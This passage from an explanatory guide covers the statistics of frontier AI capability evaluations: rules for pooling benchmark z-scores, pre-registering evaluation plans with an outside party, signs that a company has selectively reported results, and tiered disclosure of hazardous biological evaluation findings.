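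The code has one rule for combining results, which applies when a company wants lighter obligations because a new model is at least as safe as an older one. The new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". Without a margin, an equally capable new model would pass ten independent benchmarks only about 0.1% of the time, because it would have to score no higher ten times in a row. With a margin of two standard errors of the difference, it would pass 79% of the time. But a new model whose true scores were one standard error higher on every benchmark would pass 18% of the time. Pooling the ten differences would usually reveal that it was more capable, because the pooled difference would average 3.2 times its own standard error.

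### A procedure for the writer

1. Before testing, list every evaluation with its version, number of tasks, number of runs and alarm line. Write down the combining rule, the grounds for excluding a result and the results that would reverse the verdict.
2. Calculate how often the rule would raise a false alarm, and how often it would miss a model that is dangerous in the ways that matter.
3. Give a dated copy of the plan to an outside party.
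4. Tune the elicitation on separate tasks and log every run, including abandoned ones.
5. Apply the planned rule before looking for patterns. Report any pattern separately, with a correction for the search.
6. Publish all the results, every departure from the plan and whether each departure changed the verdict.

If the plan is too sensitive to publish, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The hash proves that the plan existed, but a company could publish hashes of five plans and later reveal the most convenient one, so an outside party should still hold the plan and confirm that there was only one.

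Here is how a company could report the ten z-scores used throughout. The circumstances are invented.

> The evaluation team ran ten cybersecurity evaluations on the released version of the model. The results, each in standard errors above its alarm line, were 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, −0.1, −0.4, −0.7, −1.1 and −1.6. Two weeks before the first run, the team gave a government institute the list of evaluations, the alarm lines and a rule that the capability counts as present if the pooled score of all ten is at least 1.96 or any single result is at least 2.81. For a model exactly on every line, the rule raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The pooled score was 0.32 (p = 0.38) and the highest result was 1.6, so the evaluations do not show that the capability is present. They do not rule it out either, because the true scores could plausibly average up to 0.62 standard errors above the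 lines. These figures assume independent errors, but one grader marked all ten evaluations. A correlation of 0.1 would lower the pooled score to 0.23 and raise the upper limit to 0.82. After seeing the results, the team noticed that the four highest all came from evaluations on finding software flaws. Their pooled score is 2.25, with a naive p-value of 0.012. Allowing for all 1,023 subsets the team could have chosen, the p-value is about 0.36. The team will repeat these four evaluations with fresh tasks. It excluded no completed results. Before registering the plan, it abandoned an eleventh evaluation, on cloud services, because the software did not work. It ran no test against a defended network.

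The rule has two parts because the pooled score can miss a model with one strong skill. If the true score is one standard error above the line on all ten evaluations, the rule detects the capability about 89% of the time. If it is three standard errors above the line on one evaluation and exactly on the line on the other nine, the rule detects it only about 60% of the time. A team more worried about isolated skills could lower the limit for single results and accept more false alarms.

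### Signs of selection that a reader can check

| Sign | What to check | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation from the last model's report has vanished | Its score in the last report, and whether the company ran it again | The test is saturated |
| An alarm line has moved | The verdict under the old line | Better data on how experts perform |
| The report gives a maximum without a mean | The number of runs and how much they varied | A single success is enough to prove the ability |
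| The report covers only some evaluations, or some tasks of one | The full number, and who chose the subset and when | Some tasks had faulty answer keys |
| Some evaluations have far more runs than others | Whether the evaluators fixed the numbers in advance | Some runs are much more expensive |
| The answer format or the comparison model has changed | Scores in the old format or against the old model | The new format is closer to real use |

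If a model is exactly on an alarm line and the evaluators lower that line by even half a standard error after testing, the chance of a significant result rises from 5% to about 13%.

When a report covers only a subset of the evaluations, a reader can calculate how many missing results would overturn its conclusion. The best four z-scores add up to 4.5. Adding four results exactly on their alarm lines, each with a z-score of zero, would bring the pooled score to 4.5/√8, or 1.59, just short of significance. Four missing results are therefore enough to overturn the conclusion, and fewer would be enough if the evaluators left them out because they were low.

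Reported scores that are too similar can also be a sign of selection. Suppose a report lists five results with z-scores of 1.7, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6. If the results were independent and the model were equally far above every line, they would be this close together only about 3% of the time, and differences in its true scores would normally spread them further. Results selected for exceeding 1.64 would typically look like this. A shared grader can also bring scores closer together. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the scores would be this close about 9% of the time. The pattern is therefore a reason to ask for any unreported results, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

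Readers should look for signs of selection in reassuring reports too. If an earlier evaluation is missing from a new report, it deserves at least as much attention when the last model scored high on it as when the model scored low.

### Results that are too hazardous to publish

Some details of a biological evaluation could help an attacker, and a high score alone could draw attention to what a model can do. Under STREAM, a company may leave out such details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. Under the EU code, companies similarly give the AI Office the full report, except for anything that national security law protects, while the public gets at most a summary.

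The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three tiers of disclosure for biological evaluations. The public would see the main findings and results on public benchmarks, trusted networks would get detailed methods and analysis, and a model's specific weaknesses would stay private. For several items, including the main findings, the tier may depend on the result. Tiering by result is sensible for security, but it also selects which results the public sees. If companies move alarming findings out of public view and leave reassuring ones there, the public record will make models look safer than they are.

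A third party can correct for this if its statement covers the whole suite, not just the missing details. Suppose a company runs twelve evaluations and publishes nine. An institute could confirm that it received all twelve results, that it had the list and the rule before testing, and that the rule gives the same verdict with the other three included. Publishing the pooled score of all twelve would let a reader multiply it by √12, subtract the nine published z-scores and get the sum of the other three. If revealing that sum would be hazardous, the institute can confirm only the verdict.

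Outside evaluators can also publish their own findings. SecureBio releases an independent report or statement alongside the company's when publication is appropriate, so that nobody takes its results out of context. In one such report, SecureBio said it had received two early versions of a model and run four benchmarks on the more recent one. The model got the highest score yet on the virology test, but on two other tests it scored below two older models after a correction for refusals. A company that wanted to emphasise danger could have quoted only the virology result.

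An institute that relies on the company's list of evaluations can't know about any that the company left out. To find them, it would need access to the logs of test runs and enough time to compare the logs with the registered plan.
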